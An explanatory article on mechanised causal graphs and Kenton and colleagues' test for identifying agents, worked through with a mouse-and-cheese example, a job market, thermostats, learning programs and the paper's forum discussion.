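# Causal graphs with mechanism nodes, the test for agents, and power over a person

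## What is a causal graph with mechanism nodes?

A causal graph is a diagram in which each variable is a node and an arrow runs from each cause to its direct effects. People use such graphs to work out what would happen if someone changed one of the variables.

A mechanised causal graph gives every variable a second node, which stands for the rule by which the variable gets its value, and it allows arrows between the rules. It can represent the difference between a stone that rolls because someone pushes it and a student who writes an essay because a teacher threatens them. Only the student acts because of what will follow from not acting. Both do what they would not otherwise have done, and the political scientist Robert Dahl defined power over a person in nearly those words. An ordinary causal graph draws the two cases alike, with a single arrow from the push to the rolling or from the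 threat to the essay.

### Structural causal models and interventions

A causal graph usually represents a structural causal model, which consists of a set of variables, an equation for each variable, and a random noise term for each equation. The equation for a variable V has the form V = f(parents of V, noise of V). The parents are the other variables whose values make a difference to f, and the graph has an arrow from each of them into V. All the randomness in the model comes from the noise terms, so once their values are fixed, the equations determine the value of every variable.

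*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. The mouse chooses to go left or right (D). The floor is icy, so its new position (X) matches its choice with probability p = 0.75, and otherwise it slides to the opposite square. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. U is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it does not. The graph is D → X → U, with two noise terms that matter, one for whether the mouse slips and one for where the cheese is.

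An intervention replaces a variable's equation. A hard intervention, written do(X = right), replaces the equation for X with a constant, as when someone picks the mouse up and sets it down on the right. This removes the arrow from D to X, but U still depends on X as before. A soft intervention replaces the equation with a different function, which may still depend on the variable's parents. For example, sprinkling sand on the ice so that the mouse slips one time in twenty instead of one in four would be a soft intervention on X.

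Setting a variable is different from learning its value. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a job market in which a worker, either hard-working or lazy, may go to university before applying to a firm. If hard-working people are more likely to go, learning that someone went is evidence about their temperament. But if an outsider forces the worker to go, their attendance is not evidence of temperament, because temperament comes before attendance in the causal order.

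None of this distinguishes the student from the stone. We can use the same equation, with different labels, for a stone that rolls if and only if it is pushed and a student who writes if and only if he is threatened. Hard interventions on the push and on the threat will give matching results.

### Decisions, utilities and decision rules

Influence diagrams also sort the nodes into types. A square is a decision, a diamond is a utility (something a decision-maker wants more of), and a circle is a chance variable, which covers everything else. In the mouse's diagram, D is a square, X is a circle, and U is a diamond.

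Unlike other nodes, a decision node has no equation in the model. Arrows into it represent what the agent can observe before acting. The agent supplies the missing equation, called a decision rule, which specifies what the agent does, or how likely it is to take each action, for each possible observation. Adding the rule to the other equations gives an ordinary structural causal model again, from which one can compute the agent's expected utility (the sum of each possible utility times its probability). A rule is a best response if no other rule would give the agent a higher expected utility while everyone else's rules stay the same. When all the agents play best responses to each other, they are in a Nash equilibrium. Hammond and colleagues call this sort of diagram a causal game when it has one or more agents and its arrows are causal, so that it supports interventions.

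The mouse observes nothing before it moves, so its rule is just a direction. With Kenton and colleagues' values of p = 0.75 and q = 0.9, choosing right brings the cheese with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70, and choosing left brings it with probability 0.30. The first probability minus the second is (2p − 1)(2q − 1). Right is therefore the best response when p and q are on the same side of one half, left is best when they are on opposite sides, and the two are equally good if either p or q is exactly one half. If the cheese is moved so that q = 0.1, the mouse should choose left. It should also choose left if q stays at 0.9 but the ice is so slippery that p = 0.25, because aiming left will then usually take it right.

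The best rule for D therefore depends on the equations for X and U. An influence diagram doesn't show this dependence, so one has to solve the game to find it.

### Mechanism nodes and the arrows between them

In a mechanised causal graph, each ordinary variable, called an object-level variable, has exactly one mechanism node, written with a tilde. A mechanism node's value is a whole rule rather than a single outcome. In the mouse example, X̃ gives the probability of each position given each choice, Ũ gives how getting the cheese depends on position, and D̃ is the decision rule. *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), a plain-language account of the same work, labels these nodes "iciness", "cheese distribution" and "policy".

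Arrows between ordinary variables, such as D → X, stay as they were and go by the name of object-level edges. A functional edge joins each mechanism node to the variable it governs, as in X̃ → X. The new element is the mechanism edge, an arrow from one mechanism node to another. It is there if, for some setting of all the other mechanisms, changing the first rule changes the second. By the arithmetic above, the mouse's graph has two of them, X̃ → D̃ and Ũ → D̃. No arrow goes the other way, because the ice does not become more slippery when the mouse changes its habits. (Some mechanism edges also carry a label, "terminal", on which the test for agents relies.)

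These arrows run in the opposite direction to those in the object-level graph. The choice comes first, then the position, then the cheese, but the rules for position and cheese shape the rule for the choice. Kenton and colleagues note that this resembles Scott Garrabrant's proposal that agents are ways for the future to influence the past. Nothing needs to travel backwards in time, though, because the mouse's habit depends on how the ice generally behaves and not on the particular slip about to happen.

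A mechanism can affect the outcome and still have no arrow into a given decision rule. In Hammond and colleagues' job market example, the firm leaves hiring to an automated system whose only input is whether the applicant has been to university. The worker's best response depends on the system's decision rule. Once that rule is fixed, what the firm gains or loses by hiring makes no further difference to the worker. The same is true of threats. A student who knows what the teacher will do to anyone who hands in nothing doesn't need to know why, because the teacher's motives affect the student's rule only through the teacher's rule.

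Suppose the school takes away the teacher's authority to fail anyone, and the student knows it. The student's rule for responding to threats will probably change, so the graph should have an arrow into that rule from the mechanism for what follows the student's response. Changing what happens after the stone rolls, however, doesn't change how it responds to a push, so the stone's graph has no such arrow.

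### Changes that agents can and cannot adapt to

The graph has two levels of node, so it allows two levels of intervention. An object-level intervention sets a variable on one occasion, after agents have chosen their decision rules. To compute its effect, one solves the original game and then alters the result. A mechanism intervention changes the rule that governs a variable before agents choose their decision rules, so they can adapt to the change. Computing its effect therefore means altering the game before solving it. Hammond and colleagues call these post-policy and pre-policy interventions, respectively.

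Kenton and colleagues illustrate the distinction with repeated episodes. Suppose an experimenter puts the mouse into the same three squares again and again, and the mouse learns only from earlier rounds. A mechanism intervention is a change that persists through all the rounds, such as placing the cheese mostly on the left from now on. The mouse will learn this and change its habit. An object-level intervention is a change made in one late round, after the habit has settled. If the experimenter moves the cheese only in that round, the mouse goes right as usual and finds nothing. The experimenter can find the value of D̃ by watching many rounds after the mouse has finished learning (strictly, infinitely many, as Kenton and colleagues note in a footnote).

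A job market example shows how much this can matter. Getting the job raises a worker's utility by 5, while going to university lowers it by 1 for a hard-working worker and by 2 for a lazy one. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by turning a hard worker away. Half of all workers are hard-working. In one equilibrium, every worker goes to university and the system hires only graduates, so a worker's expected utility is 3.5. In a second case, a lottery with even odds decides who goes to university.

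If the firm knows about the lottery before it sets up its hiring system, a degree no longer carries any information. Hiring a random applicant is worth 0.5 to the firm and rejecting one is worth −0.5, so the system hires everybody, and Hammond and colleagues compute an expected utility of 17/4 (4.25) for the worker. They don't calculate the result for a secret lottery, but it can be worked out from their payoffs. The system still hires only graduates, so the half of workers who lose the draw get nothing, and the expected utility falls to 1.75. The lottery therefore benefits the worker only if the firm can adapt to it, and otherwise leaves the worker much worse off.

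Hammond and colleagues remark that the two kinds of intervention differ in what agents know when they choose, not in the order of play, so the words "before" and "after" can mislead. A mouse can learn of an intervention through repetition, and a person can also be told. If a teacher privately resolves to pass everyone this term, the student's rule will not change, but it may well change if the teacher announces the decision in the first week.

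### Where an arrow between mechanisms comes from

An appendix to *Discovering Agents* uses ordinary cause and effect to derive an arrow from one rule to another. Its example is a bandit algorithm, a program that repeatedly picks one of several slot-machine arms, X, and collects a reward, U.

We can start by writing out two rounds in full. The first round has an arm X¹ and a reward U¹, the second has X² and U², and each of the four has its own mechanism node. The program learns, so its policy in the second round, X̃², depends on which arm it pulled in the first round and the reward it received. The graph therefore has arrows from X¹ and U¹ to X̃². These arrows are easy to understand because they lead from earlier events to a later policy.

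Next, we remove the first round's arm and reward from the graph but keep the influence that passed through them. The graph had a path from Ũ¹, the rule that sets each arm's reward in round one, through the reward U¹ to the policy X̃². Removing U¹ shortens this path to a direct arrow, Ũ¹ → X̃². This arrow between two mechanisms represents the first-round experience that the graph no longer shows.

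The last step is to merge the two payout rules into one node Ũ and the two policies into one node X̃. Observing the merged policy means observing the policy of round two, while intervening on a merged node means setting it in both rounds. What remains is X → U below, a mechanism node above each, and the arrow Ũ → X̃. (Dropping X¹ ought also to leave an arrow from the first policy to the second. After the merger it would run from a node to itself, and the formalism excludes such loops.)

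Suppose arm a pays out with probability 0.8 and arm b with probability 0.2. The program tries a first, then stays with it if it pays and switches if it does not. Its policy for round two is therefore to pull a with probability 0.8. Swapping the payouts in both rounds lowers that probability to 0.2, so the policy responds to the payout rule. But swapping them only in round two leaves it at 0.8, because nothing in round one reveals the change. This is why the merged node has to be set in both rounds. The same contrast holds between cheese that has moved for good and cheese that moves once.

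After one round, the program is not yet playing a best response, because a best response would pull arm a every time. The merged graph does not show this. The usual reading of D̃ as a best response assumes that the agent has finished learning or worked out the answer in some other way. The graph also does not show which of these happened, since the arrow Ũ → X̃ would appear whether the agent learned by trial and error or was told the odds.

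### The assumption that mechanisms are independent

Much work on causality rules out mechanism edges by assuming the principle of independent causal mechanisms, which says that changing one mechanism does not change any other, and that knowing one gives no knowledge of another. Kenton and colleagues cite the standard example of altitude and air temperature. Land is higher in some countries than in others, but temperature depends on altitude through the same physical law everywhere, and flattening the Alps would not change that law.

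A decision-maker violates both parts of the principle. If the place where the cheese tends to be changes, the mouse's rule changes too. Someone who sees that the mouse has settled on going left, and knows that the ice is not very slippery, can also infer that the cheese is mostly on the left, so knowing one mechanism gives information about another. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the principle fails for any decision rule and for any mechanism that bears on what some agent should do. They expect it to fail in sociological data and in data that learning programs generate during training. This is a substantial restriction because much of machine learning relies on the principle.

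Mechanism edges can also appear where there is no decision. Kenton and colleagues discuss a system that recommends content and is rewarded according to the number of clicks that a model of its user predicts. If the designers fitted that model to records of past users, a change in how people react to recommended content will change the model's predictions, and therefore the rule for the reward. So there is an arrow from the mechanism for the user's opinions to the mechanism for the reward, although neither the opinions nor the reward is a decision. An arrow into a mechanism node is therefore not enough to show that there is an agent.

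Arrows between mechanisms can form cycles. For example, the worker's best rule may depend on the hiring system's rule, and vice versa. The equations around a cycle may have no solution or more than one.

### Where the construction comes from

Mechanism nodes were introduced before the arrows between them. In a 2002 paper on influence diagrams for causal modelling, the statistician Philip Dawid gave each variable a parameter node that sets its distribution. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) note in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* that none of these nodes has parents. Kenton and colleagues write that Dawid acknowledged there could be links between the nodes but did not explore them. He was interested in marking where someone might intervene, and that still seems to be his focus. In *What Is a Causal Graph?*, Dawid (2024) recommends, as the cleanest representation, a graph with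 extra nodes that stand for interventions and are not random variables.

The arrows come from a different source, Daphne Koller and Brian Milch's 2003 extension of influence diagrams to several agents. Their aim was largely to solve games more efficiently, which required knowing which decisions can be worked out separately, so they defined strategic relevance. One decision rule is relevant to another if a change in the first can stop the second from being optimal. They drew the relevant pairs as a graph and gave a criterion for deriving the graph from the structure of the influence diagram, without solving the game. Their graph connects only decision rules.

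Hammond and colleagues combined the two. They extended relevance to the mechanisms of chance and utility variables, so a decision rule can have arrows from the iciness of the floor as well as from other players' rules. They put the mechanisms and these arrows in one graph with the object-level variables, which allows interventions at both levels. They also allowed for agents who don't play best responses, such as those who settle for a result that is good enough. If no agent's rule depends on anything else, the graph has no mechanism edges and its mechanism nodes are parentless, as in Dawid's diagram.

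Jørgensen and colleagues now prefer to leave utilities out of the graph and treat them as functions of the ordinary variables. If one agent wants more bicycles in the world and another wants fewer, giving each a utility node creates two nodes linked by logic rather than cause.

In a causal game, the modeller must declare in advance which nodes are decisions and which are utilities. Kenton and colleagues adopted the mechanised graph from then-forthcoming work by Hammond and colleagues and removed this requirement. They start with a chosen set of variables, none of them marked as a decision, and the results of interventions at both levels. They infer the mechanised graph from those results, then use the pattern of arrows between mechanisms to identify which variables are decisions and which are utilities.

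## How does the test tell an agent from an ordinary variable?

The test checks whether a rule changes when its consequences change. Kenton and colleagues write that agents "would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world in a different way". They contrast a firm that sets its price to maximise profit with a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, but the firm would probably change its price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive.

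Suppose that a firm with no costs sells 100 − bP units at price P, where b measures how sensitive its customers are to price. Its profit is P(100 − bP), which is highest at P = 50/b. If b rises from 1 to 2, the best price falls from 50 to 25. A firm that doesn't hear of the change keeps charging 50 and sells nothing. An experimenter testing whether the firm is an agent therefore has to use a mechanism intervention, which gives the firm a chance to adapt.

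Jørgensen and colleagues call an agent non-trivial only if at least two settings of the other mechanisms lead it to different rules. They point out that every variable plays a best response to a constant utility, because all rules then do equally well, so checking whether a variable's behaviour is optimal for something wouldn't be enough. Kenton and colleagues also look for a change of rule, and they check whether the rule changes because of what the variable affects.

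The test uses two algorithms. Algorithm 1 works out the mechanised graph from experiments and labels some of its edges "terminal". Algorithm 2 uses those labels to identify decisions, utilities and agents. A third algorithm does the reverse, producing a mechanised graph from a known game.

### Finding the arrows

Algorithm 1 takes as input a list of ordinary variables, a mechanism node for each, and the results of interventions on all of them. For each ordered pair of variables W and V, it holds everything else fixed, gives W different values, and compares the resulting distributions of V. It draws an arrow from W to V if, for some setting of the rest, two values of W give different distributions of V. Kenton and colleagues call this leave-one-out causal discovery.

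The mouse's graph has three ordinary variables (its choice D, its position X and the cheese U) and three mechanism nodes, which makes thirty ordered pairs. Seven of these pairs have arrows. D → X and X → U connect ordinary variables, each mechanism has an arrow to the variable it governs, and X̃ → D̃ and Ũ → D̃ connect mechanisms. There is no arrow from D to U because once the experimenter puts the mouse in a particular square, its choice doesn't affect whether it gets the cheese.

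The two arrows between mechanisms come from experiments on p (the chance that the mouse ends up where it aims) and q (the chance that the cheese is on the right). The table gives the results of the earlier formula for several pairs of values.

| p | q | Cheese if it aims right | Cheese if it aims left | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
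| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.45 | right |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 | either |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | either |

Lowering q from 0.9 to 0.1 while p stays at 0.75 changes the mouse's rule, so the graph has an arrow Ũ → D̃. Lowering p from 0.75 to 0.25 while q stays at 0.9 also changes the rule, so the graph has an arrow X̃ → D̃.

Algorithm 1 then checks that the result has the form of a mechanised graph. Exactly one mechanism must point into each ordinary variable, and no ordinary variable may point into a mechanism. If either condition fails, the algorithm stops with an error.

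### Terminal edges

Arrows between mechanisms can exist for different reasons. The mouse adapts to the ice only because its position affects whether it gets the cheese. In the recommendation system, the rule for the reward changes with users' habits only because the designers fitted the rule to data about users. Algorithm 1 separates such cases by cutting variables off from their effects and checking which responses remain.

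It makes each cut with a structural mechanism intervention, which changes a variable's rule so that the variable no longer depends on its ordinary parents. (The variable may still be random.) Cutting W off from its effects means doing this to every child of W. An edge W̃ → Ṽ is terminal if it meets two conditions:

1. Ṽ still responds to W̃ when W has no effect on its children.
2. Ṽ does not respond to W̃ when V has no effect on its children.

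If V's rule still responds to W when W has no effects, it responds to W for its own sake, and if that response stops when V has no effects, it must have been due to what V leads to. A commenter on the forum post by Kenton and colleagues noticed that they informally explain condition 2 as checking whether V's rule "still responds", although their formal definition requires it to stop.

We apply both conditions to the edge Ũ → D̃ in the mouse's graph. U has no children, so there is nothing to cut, and the earlier experiment with q shows that condition 1 holds. For condition 2, the experimenter cuts D off from X, for instance by putting the mouse on the right with probability 0.75 whatever it chooses. With q = 0.9, the mouse gets the cheese with probability 0.70 whether it aims right or left. With q = 0.1, it gets the cheese with probability 0.30 either way. The change in q makes the mouse worse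 off but gives it no reason to aim differently, so a mouse that settles ties consistently will keep its rule, which makes the edge terminal.

The edge X̃ → D̃ fails condition 1. X has one child, U, and the experimenter can cut the link between them by giving the mouse cheese with probability 0.5 wherever it stands. Aiming left or right then yields cheese with probability 0.5 at every value of p. The mouse stops adapting to the ice, because its position mattered only as a way of reaching the cheese.

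The recommendation system shows why condition 2 is necessary. Changing how people react to content changes the rule for the reward, even when those reactions have no further effects. But the reward has no effects in that diagram, so there are none to cut, and its rule still responds to how people react. The edge therefore fails condition 2 and is not terminal.

The cuts have to be mechanism interventions for the same reason that the changes in p and q do. Suppose the experimenter made the cheese independent of the mouse's position in only one late round. The mouse would not know this and would still follow the rule it had learned on the earlier ice. That rule would still depend on p, so the edge from X̃ would wrongly appear to meet condition 1.

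### Decisions, utilities and agents

Algorithm 2 labels a variable a decision if its mechanism has an incoming terminal edge, and a utility if its mechanism has an outgoing terminal edge. It labels all other variables chance variables and leaves the arrows between ordinary variables unchanged. In the mouse's graph the only terminal edge is Ũ → D̃, so D is a decision, U is a utility and X is a chance variable, as in the original influence diagram. A graph without terminal edges has no agents. For example, if X causes Y, Y causes Z, and no mechanism responds to any other, Algorithm 2 returns an ordinary causal graph.

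Algorithm 2 groups decisions and utilities by agent by finding sets of variables connected by terminal edges, ignoring the direction of those edges. *Discovering Agents* gives the example of a system that makes two decisions in a row, either of which a human may override. The mechanism of the system's only utility has a terminal edge into each decision rule, so both decisions belong to one agent.

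Another example, an actor-critic system, has two agents. It is a learning program in which the actor picks an action and the critic predicts the reward for each possible action. The chosen action leads to a new state of the environment, which determines the actual reward. Kenton and colleagues define the actor's utility as the reward the critic predicts for the chosen action. The critic's utility is minus the squared difference between the predicted and actual reward. Each utility's mechanism has a terminal edge into one decision rule, and nothing connects the two pairs.

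The same example shows why the procedure holds everything else fixed when testing for an arrow. Changing how actions affect the environment changes the critic's predictions, which in turn changes the actor's behavior. But if the experimenter holds the critic's rule fixed, the actor doesn't respond to the change. The graph therefore has an arrow from the environment's mechanism to the critic's rule and another from the critic's rule to the actor's rule, but no direct arrow from the environment's mechanism to the actor's rule.

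### What a mechanism edge asserts

The edge Ũ → D̃ requires only that D̃ respond to Ũ at some setting of the other mechanisms, which need not be the actual one. On ice with p = 0.5, the mouse is equally likely to end up on either side whatever it does, so no change in q gives it a reason to aim differently. Its graph still has the edge, because the mouse would respond on ice that gave it some control over where it ended up. D also remains a decision, although on the actual ice it doesn't affect where the mouse ends up.

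A change in Ũ does not always produce a response, even when the edge exists. With p = 0.75, moving q from 0.9 to 0.6 lowers the chance of success from 0.70 to 0.55, but right is still the better choice, so an experimenter who tried only those two values would miss the edge. One response shows that an edge exists, but showing that there is no edge requires ruling out a response at every setting. Failing to find an agent is therefore weaker evidence than finding one, unless the experimenter has tried a wide range of settings.

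The terminal label combines both kinds of claim. Condition 1 needs only one setting where the response persists after the cut. Condition 2 requires that no such setting exist, so Algorithm 1 removes the label as soon as it finds one.

A terminal edge into a person's decision rule shows that, under some arrangement of the world, the person would choose by a different rule because of the consequences. That arrangement may be very different from their actual situation.

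### The five assumptions

Kenton and colleagues prove that the two algorithms give the right answer under five assumptions:

1. Each agent's decisions and utilities form a connected group, separate from every other agent's. To check this, draw a link from each decision to each of the same agent's utilities that it affects by a path avoiding that agent's other utilities. The links must divide the decisions and utilities into one group per agent, with at least one of each in every group. (This fails if two agents share a utility, or if an agent's action affects only someone else's utility.)
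2. Every agent plays a best response in every situation, whatever mechanism interventions the experimenter makes. This implies that agents learn of the interventions and can adapt to them.
3. Agents settle ties in a fixed way. Each has a preferred order of decision rules and picks the first of those that are equally good.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal edges.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its parents by any deterministic function, or set it to any constant if it has no parents.

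Kenton and colleagues consider the first assumption the restrictive one and the others more benign. The second seems at least as demanding if the agents are people, who don't always choose what is best for them even when they know the facts. The fifth is easy to satisfy in a computer simulation, where the experimenter can rewrite any equation, but much harder elsewhere.

### What Theorem 1 proves

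If a system is a causal game that satisfies the five assumptions, running Algorithm 1 and then Algorithm 2 on it recovers the correct game graph, including the arrows between ordinary variables, the type of each variable and the grouping into agents (Theorem 1).

The proof begins with the ordinary arrows. An agent might ignore some of what it can observe, but by the fifth assumption the experimenter can impose a rule that makes the decision depend on all of it, so every arrow into the decision will show up in the experiments.

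The proof that the test finds every decision constructs an experiment. By the first assumption, a path of arrows leads from the decision D to one of the agent's utilities, U. The experimenter makes each variable on the path copy the one before it, stops everything else from responding to D, and cuts U off from its own effects. U is now 1 for one action and 0 for the other, so the agent chooses the action that makes it 1. When the experimenter inverts the rule for U, the other action becomes better, so the agent changes its decision rule and condition 1 holds. If the experimenter instead cuts D off from its effects, all decision rules have the same expected utility, and an agent that settles ties in a fixed way will not switch. Condition 2 also holds, so the edge is terminal and D is a decision. In the mouse example, the experimenter removes the ice (p = 1) and moves the cheese from always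 on the right (q = 1) to always on the left (q = 0).

The argument about utilities starts the same way, since the same experiment gives U an outgoing terminal edge. To show that only utilities have such edges, suppose that W is not a utility but its mechanism has a terminal edge into the mechanism of some V. By the fourth assumption, V must be a decision. With W cut off from its effects and every other rule held fixed, changing W's rule can affect only W, which the agent doesn't value. No rule for V becomes better or worse, so the agent has no reason to switch rules, and the edge cannot be terminal. Finally, the terminal edges are the links of the first assumption with their direction reversed, so grouping variables by terminal edges gives the correct agents.

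The proof must still show that the test never mistakes a chance variable or a utility for a decision. It does so using the fourth assumption, which says that such variables have no incoming terminal edges. The theorem therefore rules out false positives by an assumption about the system rather than deriving this from how agents behave. This assumption is hard to check without already knowing which variables are decisions.

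The theorem also assumes that the system is a causal game in which any agents maximise expected utility. It therefore shows that the test can recover the structure of such a game, but not that anything that passes the test is an agent in some further sense. Kenton (2024), in *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, limits the claim to discovery "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions", a qualification missing from the 2022 abstract.

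### Weaker conditions

According to Kenton and colleagues, the test will find a decision D under much weaker conditions, though it may then produce false positives. The agent doesn't have to choose perfectly. The model must include either a utility that D affects or a variable on the way to that utility, and whichever is included must matter enough to the agent to shape its behaviour. Some mechanism interventions must also change the agent's best policy, and the experimenter must carry them out in a way that lets the agent respond.

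To see what a false positive might look like, imagine a pump that feeds a fountain through a pipe. An engineer has wired the pump to copy its speed setting from the fountain's dial, and to return to a default setting whenever the pressure in the pipe stops responding to the pump. Turning the dial changes the pump's rule. If the pump has no effect on the pipe, turning the dial no longer changes the rule. Both conditions hold, so the pump's speed counts as a decision and the fountain's output as its utility, even if copying the dial serves no purpose at all. The fourth assumption rules the pump out by declaring that nothing except a decision may behave in this way. (One might answer that the engineer is the agent, which raises the question of what the model should include.)

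The weaker conditions also don't seem quite enough to find every decision. Suppose the mouse normally chooses well, but heads for the side where the cheese usually is when its choice makes no difference. The experimenter cuts D off from X and then moves q from 0.9 to 0.1. The mouse changes its rule from right to left, even though it gains nothing. This violates condition 2, so Algorithm 1 removes the terminal label from Ũ → D̃, and D becomes a chance variable. The mouse meets all the weaker conditions, but not the assumption about ties. A person who votes for their favourite candidate even when they know nobody will count the vote would cause the same problem.

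### Deriving the edges from a known game

Someone who already has the correct game graph can work out its mechanism edges without experiments. Algorithm 3 does this with s-reachability, Koller and Milch's graphical criterion for strategic relevance (whether changing one rule can stop another from being optimal). It uses the version in *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2021), which also covers chance and utility variables.

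To check whether a variable V is s-reachable from a decision D, we add a new parent to V that stands for a possible change in V's rule. We then treat D and everything the agent observes before choosing as known. V is s-reachable if the new parent could still carry information about at least one of the agent's utilities downstream of D.

The standard criterion for this is d-connection. Two variables are d-connected if at least one path between them is open. A path can follow arrows in either direction, and it is open if no variable along it blocks it. A link in a causal chain or a common cause blocks the path if its value is known. A common effect, where two arrows on the path meet, blocks the path unless its value or the value of something downstream of it is known.

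In the mouse's graph, D is known and the mouse observes nothing else. A new parent of X connects to U through X, and this path is open because X is unknown. A new parent of U connects to U directly. Both X and U are therefore s-reachable from D, which gives the edges X̃ → D̃ and Ũ → D̃, the same ones found in the experiments.

The job market is a better example of the rule. The worker knows their own temperament and whether they went to university. A new parent of the hiring decision is connected to the worker's utility through that decision, so the worker's rule depends on the hiring rule. A new parent of the firm's utility is not connected to the worker's utility, because the firm's utility has no effects and any path back from it would pass through a common effect the worker doesn't know. This agrees with the earlier observation that the firm's gains and losses make no difference to the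 worker once the hiring rule is fixed.

The firm knows whether the applicant went to university. Attendance is a common effect of the worker's temperament and the new parent that stands for the worker's rule, so knowing it opens a path from that new parent through temperament to the firm's utility. Intuitively, what the firm can infer about an applicant from a degree depends on who goes to university. The worker's rule and the hiring rule therefore have arrows into each other, forming a cycle.

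*On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) states that if V is relevant to D, then V is s-reachable from D. Conversely, if V is s-reachable from D, then V is relevant for some choice of the game's probabilities and payoffs and some set of decision rules, though not necessarily the actual ones. S-reachability therefore has the same "for some setting" meaning as a mechanism edge. Kenton and colleagues prove that s-reachability and mechanism edges match exactly under their five assumptions. The experimenter's ability to impose any rule is important here because it lets an experiment reach the setting at which V matters.

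Algorithm 3 also labels an edge as terminal where a path of arrows leads from D to one of the same agent's utilities without passing through another. The printed pseudocode omits the requirement that the path end at a utility, although the surrounding text and the proof include it. Followed literally, the pseudocode would label X̃ → D̃ as terminal in the mouse's graph and make the mouse's position a utility.

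Under the five assumptions, converting a game graph to a mechanised graph with Algorithm 3 and back with Algorithm 2 returns the original graph. If we start from a mechanised graph instead, converting it to a game graph and back returns the original only if every mechanism with an incoming edge also has an incoming terminal edge. The recommendation system with a reward fitted to past users breaks this condition because its reward mechanism has an incoming edge but no incoming terminal one. A game graph cannot represent that edge, so two systems can share a game graph and still respond differently to a change in their users.

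### Objections from the forum discussion

Commenters raised several objections when Kenton and colleagues presented the paper on the AI Alignment Forum. Ryan Carey, a co-author of the work on causal games, accepted that the test works once someone has divided the variables into ordinary ones and mechanisms. But a physical system doesn't come with that division, so someone would first have to decide what counts as a policy, and which of the things that shape it count as representations of the agent's influence on the world. Carey asked whether a spinal reflex is a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen. He doubted that such questions have objectively right answers, and thought the definition mainly makes clear how hard it is to identify agents.

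Tom Everitt, one of the paper's authors, agreed that the formalism relies on a division of the variables. He replied that the bandit example in the appendix shows how to get a natural one, since in a repeated game it is enough to know the ordinary variables of each round. He thought that the reflex and the ant inherit their agency from evolution, and he distinguished them from what he called "proper agents", which can adapt by themselves. The reply about repeated games seems right, but it helps less with a choice that someone makes only once, because there are no earlier rounds from which to derive a mechanism.

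Another commenter, in a critique of the paper, argued that there is no clear boundary between ordinary variables and mechanisms. For example, the diagram shows the recommendation system's model of its user as an ordinary variable, but the commenter thought it was clearly a mechanism. The commenter also pointed out that people can change their policy in response to a single event, and that others can anticipate this. If so, an arrow should run from an ordinary variable to a mechanism, which makes Algorithm 1 stop with an error. A modeller may be able to avoid the error by including the event among the things the person observes, so that a single, more complicated rule covers both the old behaviour and the new. This works only if the modeller knows in advance which events might matter.

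The commenter also thought that the word "agent" has too many other meanings and suggested "consequentialist" instead. That name would be more accurate, since both conditions for a terminal edge concern how a rule responds to consequences.

A commenter called Algon asked how much computation the procedure needs. Zachary Kenton estimated that the computation grows with the square of the number of variables, and suggested using fewer, coarser variables if that is too much. The number of pairs of variables does grow at that rate, but for each pair the procedure as written may also require testing every joint setting of the remaining variables, and the number of those settings grows exponentially.

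Everitt answered that the main value of the work is conceptual, and that it hardly matters whether practical algorithms exist. When a commenter objected that the paper repeatedly uses the terms "causal experiments", "empirical data" and "real systems", he conceded that he had overstated his point. He wrote that it is important that experiments can detect agents in principle, because this helps to ground our thinking even when we can't run the experiments.

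## Does the verdict depend on how the system is modelled?

The agent test is applied to a set of variables that someone has already chosen, so the same machine can pass in one model and fail in another. Kenton and colleagues accept this and call a variable's status as a decision or a utility "frame-dependent". How much this matters depends on whether the differences between models reflect real differences in the question being asked.

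### Before or after the design

A thermostat switches on a heater when the room is cold. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on in the cold. Its rule doesn't respond to what its signal does, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that it isn't an agent. If the designers had known about the rewired heater, however, they would probably have built a different thermostat. A model that covers the design process therefore has an arrow from the heater's rule to the thermostat's rule, and the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent.

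The same is true of programs that learn from rewards. Engineers usually freeze the program's policy when training ends, and a frozen policy won't adapt to a change in what its actions do. Retraining the program in the changed environment would produce a different policy, so the training process is an agent, although the policy generally is not. Kenton and colleagues take this to show that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

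A mechanism intervention on such a system must therefore specify when the change happens. The thermostat "adapts" only to changes made before it was designed. The question being asked usually determines which time to use. Someone checking whether a thermostat will cope with next week's new heater, for example, would place the change after the design.

### Systems that adapt without retraining

A language model with frozen weights can still change its behaviour during a conversation, because each reply depends on everything that came before it. Kenton and colleagues don't discuss this case, but we can apply their definitions to a small example.

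A user offers the model two buttons. Button a gives a reward with probability 0.8 and button b with probability 0.2. The model presses each button once, and on its third turn it presses whichever one gave a reward, choosing at random if both or neither did. The chance that only a gave a reward is 0.64, and the chance that both or neither did is 0.32, so the model presses a on its third turn with probability 0.64 + 0.32/2 = 0.80.

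Suppose we model only the third press and treat the first two as part of its rule, as in the earlier derivation for the slot-machine program. Swapping the payouts for the whole conversation lowers the probability of pressing button a to 0.20, so the rule responds to the payouts. If both buttons pay with the same probability, the choice makes no difference, and the model presses each button half the time whatever that probability is. The third press is therefore a decision, because its rule responds to the payouts only when the press has consequences.

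But we could also include the first two presses and their results as things the model observes. Its rule is then "press whichever paid", which is the same for all payouts, so there is no arrow into the rule and the third press is not a decision. The weights are identical in the two cases. The cases differ in whether the model's experience is an input to its rule or part of what forms the rule.

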